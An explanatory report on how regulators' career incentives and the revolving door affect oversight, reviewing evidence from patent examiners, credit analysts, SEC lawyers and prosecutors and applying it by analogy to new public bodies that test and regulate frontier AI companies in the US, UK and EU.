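# How Career Incentives of Regulators Shape AI Oversight Under Industry Pressure

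## What are regulators' career incentives, and who oversees AI companies?

A regulator's career incentives are the ways an official's decisions on the job can affect their own career. For example, a bank inspector's superiors may promote or dismiss them, a bank may later hire them, and newspapers may blame them for a bank's collapse. Economists and political scientists have studied these pressures for half a century, mostly in finance, patents, utilities and American federal agencies. Since 2023, several governments have set up bodies to test or police frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable AI models, and the staff of these bodies may face similar pressures. Most of the bodies are about three years old or younger, so the older research applies to them only by analogy.

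Suppose an official at a public testing body has early access to a model that a company wants to release next week. In a few of her trials, after she gets around its safeguards, the model gives real help with breaking into a computer network. But the help may be no better than what a skilled person could find in a manual, and a colleague suspects a flaw in the test. A competent and honest official could report a serious problem and recommend a delay, which would anger the company and anyone in government who wants a smooth launch. She could also, just as competently and honestly, describe the result as preliminary, put it in an annex and propose more work after the release.

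### Four ways the decision comes back to her

Career incentives affect a regulator most directly through her superiors. If the head of her agency, or the politician above, wants good relations with an AI company, she may lose a promotion or, where civil-service protection is weak, her job for a warning that delays the company's launch. If her superiors want to look vigilant, the same warning may advance her career. They don't have to threaten her, because she usually knows what they would like to hear.

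Regulators' hopes for their next job may also affect their decisions. Few people can evaluate a frontier model, and the companies that build these models are the obvious employers for those who can, often at salaries a public body cannot match. An official who hopes to work for one of them may not want to be named on a report that disrupted a launch. But a company might also want to hire an official who found a flaw its own engineers missed, which could encourage thorough work. It is unclear from theory alone which effect is larger.

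Either mistake could also damage her reputation with fellow researchers and the public. A false alarm comes to light within days because the company will dispute it, whereas a missed danger may surface months later or never, and by then a dozen people share the blame. But if the harm is large and someone can trace it to her annex, she may be blamed for the rest of her career.

The last channel is a regulator's own belief in the mission. People who accept lower pay to work for a public body often do so because they care about its purpose, and acting against that purpose troubles them even if nobody is watching. But the mission doesn't always favor strictness. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which tests AI models for the US government, is also industry's "primary point of contact" within the government. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing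 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The EU's AI Office also has two roles. Under the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), it is to help enforce the law on AI and to support the "accelerated development" and use of trustworthy AI. An official who believes in the second role may sincerely regard a needless delay as a failure.

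### How capture can happen without a bribe

Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees at the public's expense. George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) established the idea in economics by treating regulation as something an industry can acquire. The state can do things for firms that they cannot do for themselves, such as keeping out competitors. A small, well-organized industry has far more at stake per person than the scattered public, and it can reward politicians with votes and money. Ernesto Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture: A Review* (2006) distinguishes a broad sense of the term, in which special interests influence any kind of state intervention, from a narrow one, in which regulated firms manipulate the agency meant to control them. Career incentives matter most to the narrow sense because it concerns the people inside the agency.

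The revolving door is the movement of people between a regulator and the industry it regulates, in either direction. This movement is not by itself capture. An engineer who leaves a frontier AI company for a testing body may know better than anyone where that company's models fail. To prove capture, a researcher has to show that decisions favored the industry and that better decisions for the public were available. The second is harder to show, especially for AI, because experts disagree about what makes a model safe enough to release.

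People have career concerns when their decisions today are influenced by how those decisions will look to future employers, superiors or peers. The standard model comes from Bengt Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999). In this model, a worker's output each year is the sum of ability, effort and luck. Employers see only the total and base next year's pay on their best guess of the worker's ability, so the worker puts in more effort than the contract requires in order to look able. How much more depends on how much output reveals about ability. If ability accounts for half of the variance in output and luck for the other half, one extra unit of output raises the employers' guess by half a unit. The incentive is strongest early in a career, when employers know least about the person, and fades as a record builds up.

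For an official, the "employers" are whoever will decide on her next post, and the "output" is whatever they happen to see, which may have little to do with how well she protects the public. A finding that the agency never publishes does not improve her reputation among outside researchers, but her superiors know of it, and the company usually does too.

Career incentives can distort oversight without a bribe or explicit deal, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that delaying a safe model does the public 1 unit of harm and releasing a dangerous one does 4. An official who cares only about the public should report a problem whenever she thinks it more than 20 percent likely to be real, because at 20 percent the expected harm from silence (0.2 × 4) equals the expected harm from a delay (0.8 × 1). In general the threshold is *D* / (*D* + *H*), where *D* is the harm from a needless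 delay and *H* the harm from a missed danger.

Now suppose that a false alarm would hurt her personally as much as it hurts the public. She counts the delay as 2, and the threshold rises to 2/6, about 33 percent. She now puts every problem she thinks is between 20 and 33 percent likely in the annex. She hasn't lied, nobody has offered her anything, and she could defend each decision on its merits. The bias can also run the other way. If she fears being blamed for a disaster and counts a missed danger as 8, the threshold falls to 1/9, about 11 percent, and she delays models that ought to be released.

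This is also why anti-corruption rules catch so little of the bias. American criminal law bars a federal official from taking part in a matter that affects the finances of a company with which the official is negotiating a job. It does not cover the months or years before any negotiation, when the official only hopes to work there. And since each decision is defensible on its own, the bias shows up, if at all, only as a pattern across many decisions.

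### Bodies that can only test

What the official can do with her finding depends on whom she works for. An AI oversight body is any public body that tests AI models or enforces rules on AI companies, and some have no enforcement powers.

One of them is CAISSI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and standards. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, and then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a name that appears in older documents. The current name follows an order President Trump signed on September 29, 2026, which replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch, according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence*.

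The center's tasks, as listed by NIST, include making voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and helping industry write voluntary standards. The evaluations focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Nothing on the list lets the center demand access to a model, stop a release or impose a fine. Companies take part voluntarily, as Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI did in May 2026 when they agreed to testing before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

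The Commerce Department appoints the director of CAISI. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has been acting director since July 2026 (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). Raman's NIST post is a presidential appointment, and some CAISI staff now also answer to the White House, so there are few layers between political leaders and the center's staff.

The center receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The British government founded that counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and placed it inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The department, which answers to a minister, appoints a civil servant as the institute's director. The institute's researchers test models with the companies' agreement.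 Parliament has not given them the power to compel access, order changes or impose fines, so their warnings have no more legal force than the US center's, despite the institute's larger budget.

Evaluators who need a company's consent to test its models face a pressure that ordinary inspectors do not. A company that dislikes a report can delay sharing its next model or refuse to share it, and the official's superiors know that. An evaluator whose report leads the company to withdraw access has damaged the agency, even if the report was right. At such an agency, the official in the example can warn the company and her superiors, and can publish her findings if they let her, but the company decides whether to release the model.

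### Bodies that can order or fine

The European Union has the strongest powers of any body described here. Its AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, put duties on providers of general-purpose AI models from August 2025. The European Commission could not enforce those duties until August 2, 2026, as Soares explained in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). A separate amendment delayed the rules for certain "high-risk" uses of AI until December 2027 or later, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), but the powers over model providers began on schedule.

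*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how those powers increase in steps. The Commission can first require a provider to hand over documents, including technical documentation and summaries of training data. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may extend to source code. It can then request that the provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model (European Commission, *Article 93*).

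A provider that ignores the request can be fined. Under *Article 101* in the European Commission's edition of the act, the maximum fine is 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a provider that withholds information or refuses access for an evaluation. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1 percent for those two offenses, but the official text has no such tier. For Alphabet, Google's parent, 3 percent comes to more than €9 billion.

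The AI Office, part of the European Commission's digital policy department (DG CONNECT), investigates possible infringements and helps to prepare decisions, but the Commission itself, a body of political appointees, adopts them. The Commission also appoints its own directors. The Office's first head, Lucilla Sioli, was previously the Commission's director for AI and digital industry, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024). Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that the Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit.

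If the official in the example worked at the Office, her finding could start a procedure that ends in a recall, but the case could also close without one. Before requesting measures, the Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. Officials must judge whether to open a dialogue and which commitments are good enough, and career incentives can influence those judgments without anyone breaking a rule. A company that is fined can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine, so an official who presses a weak case risks a public defeat.

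Two American states can fine AI developers but do not run a testing program. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026, created no new regulator. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, whose director the governor appoints. Only the attorney general can sue over a violation, for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Californians elect their attorney general, who therefore has to consider voters and, quite possibly, a campaign for higher office when deciding whether to sue.

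New York did create an oversight office. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, places it inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The governor appoints the department's superintendent with the consent of the state senate. Fines again depend on an elected attorney general, who can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Developers' duties under the act begin on January 1, 2027, so the office has no enforcement record yet.

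## Do regulators go easy on firms that might hire them?

AI oversight bodies are too new for anyone to compare their officials' decisions with the jobs those officials later took. The US Patent and Trademark Office has a much longer record. Its public data show which examiner decided each patent application, which law firm filed it and the outcome, and a public register lists where former examiners now practice. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018, last revised July 2024) combines these records to look for a leniency effect, in which regulators treat a firm more gently because it might hire them.

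### How a patent examiner's job works

A patent application contains one or more claims, the sentences that define what nobody else may make or use without permission. The examiner usually rejects some or all of them at first. The applicant then narrows the wording and tries again, sometimes several times and for further fees. Almost any application could become a patent with narrow enough claims, so applicants usually abandon one because the examiner would accept only claims too narrow to be worth having. A lenient examiner can therefore help an applicant by granting a patent that a stricter colleague would have blocked or by letting the claims stay broad.

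Most inventors, and large companies such as General Electric, hire specialized law firms to handle their patent applications. These firms also recruit former examiners and mention them in their promotional material. After two years at the patent office, an examiner earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000 a year with bonuses, while a new patent attorney can make as much as $160,000. An examiner might therefore want to please the law firm that files the application rather than the inventor. The law firm benefits from each patent because patents justify its fees.

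The study's main data set contains just over one million patent applications from late 2001 to the end of 2015, of which examiners granted 63 percent. The office sends each application to a group of examiners with the right technical background, which assigns it to a member roughly at random. If examiners could choose their cases, one who wanted to please a law firm could pick its strongest applications and approve them without granting any undeserved patents. Earlier research by Righi and Simcoe makes such selection unlikely, because it found that examiners specialize in particular technologies but not in applications of high or low value.

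### Nine to twelve extra patents per hundred

Patent examiners who later left for private practice granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to the firms that hired them than to other firms. They granted about 67 of every 100 applications from other firms, slightly more than the office's average of 63, and 76 to 79 of every 100 from their future employers.

The lower figure comes from the strictest comparison, which measures each examiner against her own other decisions and adjusts for each law firm's usual success rate. Suppose an examiner approves 67 percent of the applications she sees, and her colleagues approve a certain law firm's applications about as often as any other firm's. If she approves 76 percent of that firm's applications, neither her general generosity nor the firm's general quality can explain the nine-point gap. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of about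 3 to 14 points, so the data support the direction of the effect much better than its size.

Examiners also granted broader patents to firms that later hired them. On average, examination adds about 65 words to the shortest claim that stands on its own, and the extra words usually narrow it by adding qualifications. Examiners added 11.5 to 13.9 fewer words for these firms. The data on claims contain many transcription errors, and some of the estimates shrink when Tabakovic and Wollmann trim extreme values, but all of them still show fewer added words.

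Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations from later patents. Economists use such citations as a rough measure of an invention's importance. If an examiner lowers the bar for one firm, the extra patents she grants it should be weaker and reduce the firm's average, which is what happened. If the firm had sent her better inventions, its patents should have drawn at least as many citations as the others she granted.

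The patents these examiners granted drew 6 to 9 percent more citations overall than those granted by colleagues who stayed, so they were not careless in general. They also granted about 7 percent more patents than their colleagues to firms that never hired them, but the two economists are reluctant to treat this as evidence of capture, since examiners who leave may differ in many ways from those who stay.

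### Innocent explanations

Law firms might prefer to hire examiners who are lenient with everybody. That would be a selection effect, a pattern caused by who joins, leaves or is hired rather than by anyone changing their behavior. Comparing each examiner only with herself rules this out, but she might still be lenient with one firm for reasons unrelated to her career. She may like the firm's work, approve more of it, and later apply there because she thinks well of the place. Or the firm may notice that she has been easy on its applications and offer her a job she never planned to seek.

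Firms might hire examiners who were already friendly to them, so Tabakovic and Wollmann also looked at firms that did not hire the examiner but might have. Surveys of job seekers suggest that location matters most to them once they have settled on a type of work, so an examiner who joined a Chicago law firm had probably considered others in Chicago. After dropping every application from the firm that hired the examiner, the economists found that examiners granted 6.2 to 11 percent more patents to other firms in the same ZIP code, or about 4 to 7 more per 100 applications. Firms elsewhere in the same city got 1 to 3 more per 100. Since these firms never hired the examiner, picking out a friendly one cannot explain their advantage. The result also suggests that the main estimate is somewhat low, because its comparison group includes some firms that the examiner was probably hoping to join.

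If examiners go easy on law firms that might hire them, they should be more lenient when jobs are plentiful, whereas an examiner's liking for a firm has no obvious reason to change with the job market. Private firms hired about three times as many examiners in good years such as 2005 as in bad ones such as 2009. Leniency toward later employers averaged 16 percentage points in years of strong private-sector job growth, compared with 7.4 points in weak years. This pattern rests on only about fifteen yearly estimates, but it also appears, more clearly, for neighboring firms.

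The last test uses the location of the examiners' universities. Former examiners tended to find work near where they had studied, and they had chosen their university before they examined any patents, so a law firm's applications could not have influenced that choice. Examiners who later left granted more patents to firms near their old university. Those who stayed at the office did not, which counts against loyalty to a college town as the explanation.

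Nostalgia is still a possible explanation, however. Chicago Booth Review's *Should We Stop the Revolving Door?* describes a study in which Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Ryan Israelsen found that credit analysts rated municipal bonds from their home state more generously than other analysts did. This generosity came from analysts who had moved away, while those who still lived in the state were harsher. Kimberly Cornaggia attributed this to fond memories and doubted that the analysts were seeking jobs. A homesick patent examiner might likewise be fond of the firms back home and unusually likely to leave for one. But homesickness doesn't explain well why leniency doubles when law firms are hiring.

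### What the patent study leaves unproved

The study contains no evidence that any law firm offered an examiner a job in return for a patent. An explicit bargain, a tacit understanding and a habit of not annoying people one may need later would all produce the same pattern in the data. Wollmann told Chicago Booth Review that he did not think law firms phone new examiners with offers, and that he thought it more likely that examiners learn to consider their future careers when they make decisions.

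The study also does not measure the total harm. Examiners who later left for private practice handled only 7 percent of applications, and their later employers filed only some of those. Citations measure a patent's influence on later inventions, but not the harm an undeserved patent did to the competitors it shut out. Tabakovic and Wollmann say that the leniency may not be the patent office's most pressing problem, or even the main reason law firms hire particular examiners.

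They also warn that the results alone do not justify restricting where officials may work after leaving government. A ban might deter talented people from joining the office. The hope of a better job may also make examiners work much harder, and the high citation counts of the other patents granted by examiners who left are at least consistent with that. Their data show that examiners favored certain firms, but not whether the office would do better work without the prospect of outside jobs.

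### Smaller effects among credit analysts

Credit rating agencies are private companies that grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Like regulators, their analysts judge firms that may later hire them. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared these analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings. It found that analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers before switching jobs, and that those ratings became less informative, judged against market measures of credit quality.

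The inflation was modest, averaging between 0.18 and 0.23 of a notch, according to Chicago Booth Review. A notch is one step on the rating scale, such as from A to A+, so this is equivalent to raising about one rating in five by a full step. Unlike the patent examiners, the analysts did not also favor other firms they rated. One likely reason is that mistakes in credit ratings are easier to see. Other agencies rate the same borrowers, and an agency known for bad ratings may lose business. Nobody routinely examines the same patent application twice, and the patent office has no competitor.

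*The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2019) found that the hope of an outside job could both improve analysts' work and bias it. The study, published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2020, followed 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's and the 24,406 ratings they gave from 2000 to 2009 to securitized products, which are bundles of loans sold to investors. Of the analysts, 27 percent later joined a prestigious investment bank that arranged deals rated by Moody's, and 13 percent joined a bank whose deals they had rated personally. Kempf judged their accuracy by how much Moody's later had to correct the ratings. A separate team makes those corrections, so analysts could not hide their own mistakes.

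The banks were more likely to hire accurate analysts. In any given period, about 7 in 100 analysts moved to one of these banks, but the rate was 12 or 13 in 100 among analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate than others rating similar products at the time. The prospect of a job also seems to have made analysts more accurate. When the chance of being hired rose by one standard deviation, accuracy improved by 38 to 44 percent. This is a human capital effect, in which regulators work harder or more strictly because skill and toughness make them more valuable to later employers.

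General optimism did not help an analyst get hired, but optimism about one bank's deals did raise the chance of a job at that bank, which fits what Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia had found. Kempf thinks the incentive to be accurate is usually stronger. In the 2017 draft of *The Job Rating Game*, the reason is that an analyst gains little from favoring one bank when the next employer will probably be another. Analysts were almost four times as likely to move soon to a bank whose products they were not rating as to one whose products they were.

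An analyst's favorable opinion may also be sincere. Ben Lourie found that in the year before they left, stock analysts issued more favorable forecasts about their future employers and downgraded those employers' competitors. But Lourie told Chicago Booth Review that this did not prove the analysts were trading favorable coverage for jobs, since a company is unlikely to hire someone who thinks badly of it.

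Kempf's draft also helps explain why research on the revolving door seems so contradictory. Studies of securities lawyers and bank supervisors have mostly compared officials who left with those who stayed, without isolating how they treated their eventual employer, and they tend to find that tougher officials get the jobs. Studies of how officials treated the specific firm that later hired them tend to find leniency. Both findings can be true of the same person. An examiner may be strict with most firms because strictness makes her employable, but lenient with the one about to interview her.

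### Federal prosecutors and corporate defendants

In *From Prosecutor to Partner*, Miller and Curry (2026) linked federal prosecutors' careers to the outcomes of their cases against corporations, using data that begin in 2001. Prosecutors who later left for private practice were more lenient toward corporate defendants than those who stayed in government. The difference was clearest in cases involving big law firms, where such prosecutors are most likely to go next.

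These prosecutors have wide discretion. Under the Justice Department's manual, they should weigh ten factors when deciding how to treat a company, in addition to those that apply to individuals. The ten include how widespread the wrongdoing was and how a conviction would affect bystanders. A prosecutor who settles for less can usually give respectable reasons.

The evidence is weaker than the patent study's in that it mainly compares prosecutors who left with those who stayed, and people drawn to corporate defense work may have been milder toward companies from the start. The link with big law firms makes this less likely, but larger firms may also be better at getting good terms for their clients. The registry behind the study also leaves out cases in which prosecutors charged an individual but declined to charge the company, so the data don't cover all the decisions where prosecutors could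 be lenient.

Some people who know the system well doubt that the revolving door softens prosecutors much. Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, argued that convicting a senior executive makes a prosecutor's career, and that this more than offsets any wish to please the defense bar. Miller and Curry reply that convictions of individuals help mainly with promotion inside government, whereas a negotiated corporate settlement shows a future employer the kind of judgment it wants. A prosecutor could then be harsh with the executive and accommodating to the firm. That is plausible, but they could not test it because they lacked data on the cases where companies escaped charges. Toughness toward companies clearly doesn't rule out a job in corporate defense. Michael Loucks, who won a record $2.3 billion settlement from the drug company Pfizer, was working at the law firm Skadden, Arps a year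 after leaving government.

### Why a job can work better than a bribe

A firm that wants to reward lenient officials cannot put the promise in a contract, and once an official has decided in its favor, it has no further need of her. So it is not obvious why she would trust the firm. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) answers this with a model of a firm that deals with many officials, one after another.

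In each round the firm wants approval for a product that is worth *G* to it. With probability *q* the product is unsafe, and the official finds evidence of this. She can report the evidence, which blocks the product, or try to hide it. With probability *η* the evidence cannot be hidden, and otherwise hiding it lowers her payoff by *c*. She then leaves the agency, and the firm may offer her a job. It can pay her the going rate or add a premium for officials who reported nothing. Hiring is public, so each new official knows how the firm treated her predecessors.

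Once the firm has its approval, it could save money by withholding the premium. But later officials would notice and start reporting everything they found. The firm therefore keeps its promise only if the premium is small compared with what it expects to gain from future leniency. The largest premium it can credibly promise is

*δq*(1 − *η*)*G* / (1 − *δqη*),

where *δ*, between 0 and 1, is the weight the firm gives to the next round relative to the present one.

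In their charts, De Chiara and Schwarz assume that a product is worth 20 and is unsafe half the time, and that officials can hide the evidence in one case out of five. Leniency then brings the firm an average of 2 per round (0.5 × 0.2 × 20). If *δ* is 0.9, the firm can credibly promise a premium of up to about 2.8. Hiding the evidence costs the official only 0.5, so she hides it. If *δ* is 0.2, because the firm rarely deals with the agency or cares only about the current product, the most it can credibly promise is about 0.43, and she reports what she found. She switches from reporting to hiding at a *δ* of about 0.23.

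A secret bribe would not encourage leniency the way a future job can. Later officials would not see whether the firm had paid, so it would lose nothing by breaking its promise, and officials know this. If the firm paid in advance, the official could keep the money and report the evidence anyway. A job is visible to everyone, and the firm can always give the lawful explanation that it hired her for her expertise. Nobody needs to discuss the arrangement because new officials can see where their predecessors went, so there is no conversation for a whistleblower to disclose or an investigator to find.

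The patent office fits the model fairly well, since at least six law firms each filed more than 10,000 applications over the years that Tabakovic and Wollmann studied. But a fit with one agency does not test the theory. The theory assumes that firms reward leniency on purpose, whereas the banks in Kempf's data mostly rewarded accuracy. It also assumes that officials cannot invent evidence against a firm, and that newcomers can tell roughly how well their predecessors did. De Chiara and Schwarz suggest barring officials from jobs at a firm only when their decisions favored it, so that those who reported bad news could still be hired there.

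By analogy, a frontier AI company and a public testing body would satisfy the model's condition of frequent interaction, because they deal with each other again at each major release. The model provides no evidence on whether AI companies reward leniency.

### The conditions that made leniency possible

An official has little reason to please an industry that rarely recruits from her agency, and agencies differ greatly in how often industry hires their staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) reports that 495 of 6,430 directors and executives at the largest American listed companies had worked in government, including 65 at the Federal Reserve but few or none at the Federal Trade Commission or the Environmental Protection Agency. The count covers only top posts, so it misses most moves by junior staff. Companies also appoint 10 to 29 percent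 more former regulators after the rules that apply to them become markedly stricter, according to *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*.

Besides this demand, the patent office had several other features that made leniency easy. Research on one agency cannot show which of them mattered most, but the contrast with credit ratings gives some clues.

One examiner makes each decision, and the law firm knows who it is. The cover sheet on the patent office's letters gives the examiner's full name, the law firm's name and address, and very little else. When the office wrote about Google's application for PageRank, the method that ranked its search results, the sheet named the law firm Harrity & Snyder but not Google. The examiner therefore knew which firm would remember her. If a committee had signed the letter, no member could have expected much gratitude for it.

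She also had wide discretion. A claim seldom has one correct breadth, so a generous decision looks much like a reasonable one. Generosity is also hard to detect when a prosecutor weighs ten factors. It is easier to detect in a credit analyst's rating, which investors can check in a few years against what the borrower paid.

The law requires a supervisor to review every decision by a junior examiner, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe this approval as mostly a "rubber stamp." Supervisors have their own cases and are judged on how much their group produces, so sending work back counts against them. Examiners can also submit many decisions at the end of a reporting period, when nobody has time to read them. At Moody's, by contrast, a separate team revisited the ratings, and its corrections gave employers a way to recognize good analysts. Hope of an outside job may do less damage where someone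 independent checks the work, because favors are easier to catch and officials can show employers that their work is accurate.

Finally, the law firm that might hire the examiner received each rejection and grant directly from her, and its lawyers could ask to discuss a case with her by phone or in person. The people harmed by a bad patent, mainly competitors and their customers, usually did not know she existed.

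## When does the hope of an industry job make regulators tougher?

Some employers want former officials who were good at the job, which gives officials a reason to do it well. *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion* (Che, 1995) models this human capital effect and describes two ways the prospect of an industry job can help the public. An official who studies accounting to become more employable also gets better at spotting false accounts. And since employers cannot observe her ability directly, she may enforce the rules more aggressively to demonstrate it.

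Che went further and argued that a government can gain from tolerating some collusion between officials and firms. An inspector who hopes to be rewarded for keeping quiet must first find something the firm wants hidden, so she looks harder. Some of these deals fall through, and the public then benefits from what she found.

The argument depends on why firms hire former officials. Officials will acquire knowledge if firms hire for that, but if firms hire for friends inside the agency, officials will spend their time making friends and will probably avoid quarrels. Theory cannot settle which of these employers want, so researchers have studied the careers of securities lawyers, bank regulators and the heads of federal agencies.

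### Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission

Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, often leave for law firms that defend companies against it. In *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (2015), DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues studied 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false company accounts from 1990 to 2007. According to their 2014 manuscript, *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, 196 of the lawyers still worked at the SEC when data collection ended in 2011, 103 had joined private law firms and 37 had gone elsewhere.

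The researchers measured toughness by how much money the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the civil case, and whether the SEC named the company's chief executive as a defendant. Charging a chief executive takes more work because individuals tend to fight harder than companies do, and it risks offending people who could influence the SEC lawyer's next job. Whether the SEC won was not a usable measure because about 93 percent of the cases settled, and a settlement can mean that either side gave in.

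On these measures, lawyers who left for law firms differed little from other SEC lawyers, except that they collected more money in the cases where the SEC collected any. A clearer pattern appeared when the researchers counted how often each law firm had defended a client against the SEC. Compared with lawyers who joined a typical firm, those who joined a firm at the 75th percentile of that count had collected 28 percent more in damages while at the SEC. Their cases were also 6.8 percent more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4 percent more likely to name the chief executive.

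DeHaan and colleagues interpret this as a human capital effect. Firms that regularly face the SEC have the most use for someone who knows how it builds a case, so SEC lawyers who hoped to work at those firms had the most to gain from building good cases.

Talent could also explain the result, since the best lawyers may both win more and get the best jobs. The result held after the researchers adjusted for education, experience and each lawyer's estimated likelihood of leaving. They add that the explanation matters little for policy because the SEC got tougher cases from these lawyers either way. They are right about the lawyers' record, but if talent explains it, the study doesn't show whether the hope of a job made anyone work harder.

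There were two exceptions to this pattern. The link between later joining a specialist law firm and criminal proceedings was weaker for lawyers at the SEC's Washington headquarters. Lawyers can most easily build connections with senior officials there, so some may have focused on that instead of on their cases. The SEC also collected less money when the defense firms in a case employed more former SEC lawyers, although criminal proceedings and charges against chief executives were no less common. If this was favoritism, it was toward former colleagues working for the defense.

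### Why one critic rejected the SEC study

The journal that published the study also published a critique of it. In *Discussion of "The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes"*, Hayes (2015) examined how the study measures revolving-door incentives and the quality of oversight, and called its limitations "too great to allow for meaningful conclusions."

Hayes's verdict seems too harsh for the finding that lawyers who left were no softer on average in the cases they brought, but about right for the claim that ambition made some of them tougher. The study infers what a lawyer hoped for from the job the lawyer eventually took, possibly years after the case. The measure of a specialist law firm is also weak. The typical firm that hired an SEC lawyer had defended one case in the sample, and a firm at the 75th percentile had defended about two, so the 28 percent difference rests on a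 gap of about one case. The damages result also lost its statistical significance when the researchers ranked law firms by prestige instead.

Patent examiners favored the particular firms that later hired them. The SEC data also cannot show whether SEC lawyers do the same, because no lawyer in the sample joined a law firm he had litigated against. The researchers suspect that lawyers avoid such an obvious conflict of interest. Four lawyers did join a firm that had once defended a case alongside a law firm they had litigated against, but for three of the four, the joint defense came after the lawyer had left the SEC.

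They also leave out every case the SEC dropped. The agency does not say whom it investigated without bringing charges, so a lawyer could have been lenient before any case began. DeHaan and colleagues tried to get around this by looking at scandals that drew heavy press coverage, where the SEC had little choice about whether to sue. Any favors in these cases would have had to come through milder charges or smaller penalties. The researchers found no sign of that, but the test is indirect.

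The SEC study omits decisions made before formal charges go forward, and evidence on federal prosecutors suggests that this gap is important. Miller and Curry studied 1,588 corporate cases in 16 federal districts, including cases that ended without a conviction. They counted an outcome as lenient if the company avoided both a guilty plea and a trial. Companies got a lenient outcome in about 30 percent of cases, but in 37 percent when the prosecutor later left for private practice. Most of the difference came from agreements not to prosecute at all, which are made before formal charges go forward. Prosecutors who later left also imposed fines about $28,500 smaller.

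### Routine reviews of company filings

Most of the SEC's contact with companies happens outside court. By law, its staff must review each listed company's filings at least once every three years. If they think a disclosure is inadequate, they send the company a comment letter and negotiate over what to change (*The SEC Revolving Door and Comment Letters*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Former staff often represent outside parties before the agency. Between 2001 and 2010, more than 400 of them filed statements that they intended to do so.

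Research on SEC comment letters gives mixed evidence of regulatory capture. In *Is the SEC captured?*, Heese, Khan and Ramanna (2017) found that companies with political connections received more reviews, and that these reviews covered more issues and involved higher-ranking staff. But earlier studies had found that such companies faced fewer enforcement actions, and companies surely prefer a letter to a lawsuit. The study also examines political connections rather than jobs, so it bears only indirectly on the revolving door.

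Regulators who move the other way, from industry into the agency, may bring loyalties with them. A 2026 study by Kubic, Silva and Toynbee found bias in filing reviews by SEC staff who had come from industry. The researchers explain in Texas McCombs' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* that the bias fades over several years as old professional identities weaken. DeHaan and colleagues, by contrast, found no difference between trial lawyers who had come from law firms and those who had not, but they had career histories for fewer than a third of their observations.

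Doing a firm a favor may be harder at the SEC than at the patent office, partly because of how SEC staff work. According to *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas 2019), their daily work is collaborative and passes through several levels of review, which leaves little room for one person to help a firm. Cox and Thomas worry more about the directors of the SEC's main divisions, who have more freedom to decide what the agency will pursue.

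### Bank regulators in booms and crackdowns

Bank regulators leave for industry more often when the economy is good. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected about 35,000 CVs from a professional networking site, all of people who had worked for the Federal Reserve or another federal or state bank regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, about 3 percent of the people in the sample moved from the private sector into regulation each year, whether or not the economy was doing well. The share moving from regulation to the private sector varied much more. Outside recessions it averaged around 3.5 percent in the 1990s, with a peak of 5 percent, and it fell by more than a percentage point around recessions.

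This exchange of staff is still slow. Each year, moves in both directions added up to about 9 percent of the sample, while about 20 percent of comparable private-sector workers changed jobs. But the agencies were finding it harder to keep people. A trend line fitted to the whole period suggests that about 88 percent of those who started in 1988 stayed for three years or more, compared with 64 percent of those who started in 2008. The typical stay was six years, and staff with graduate degrees left about two years sooner than others.

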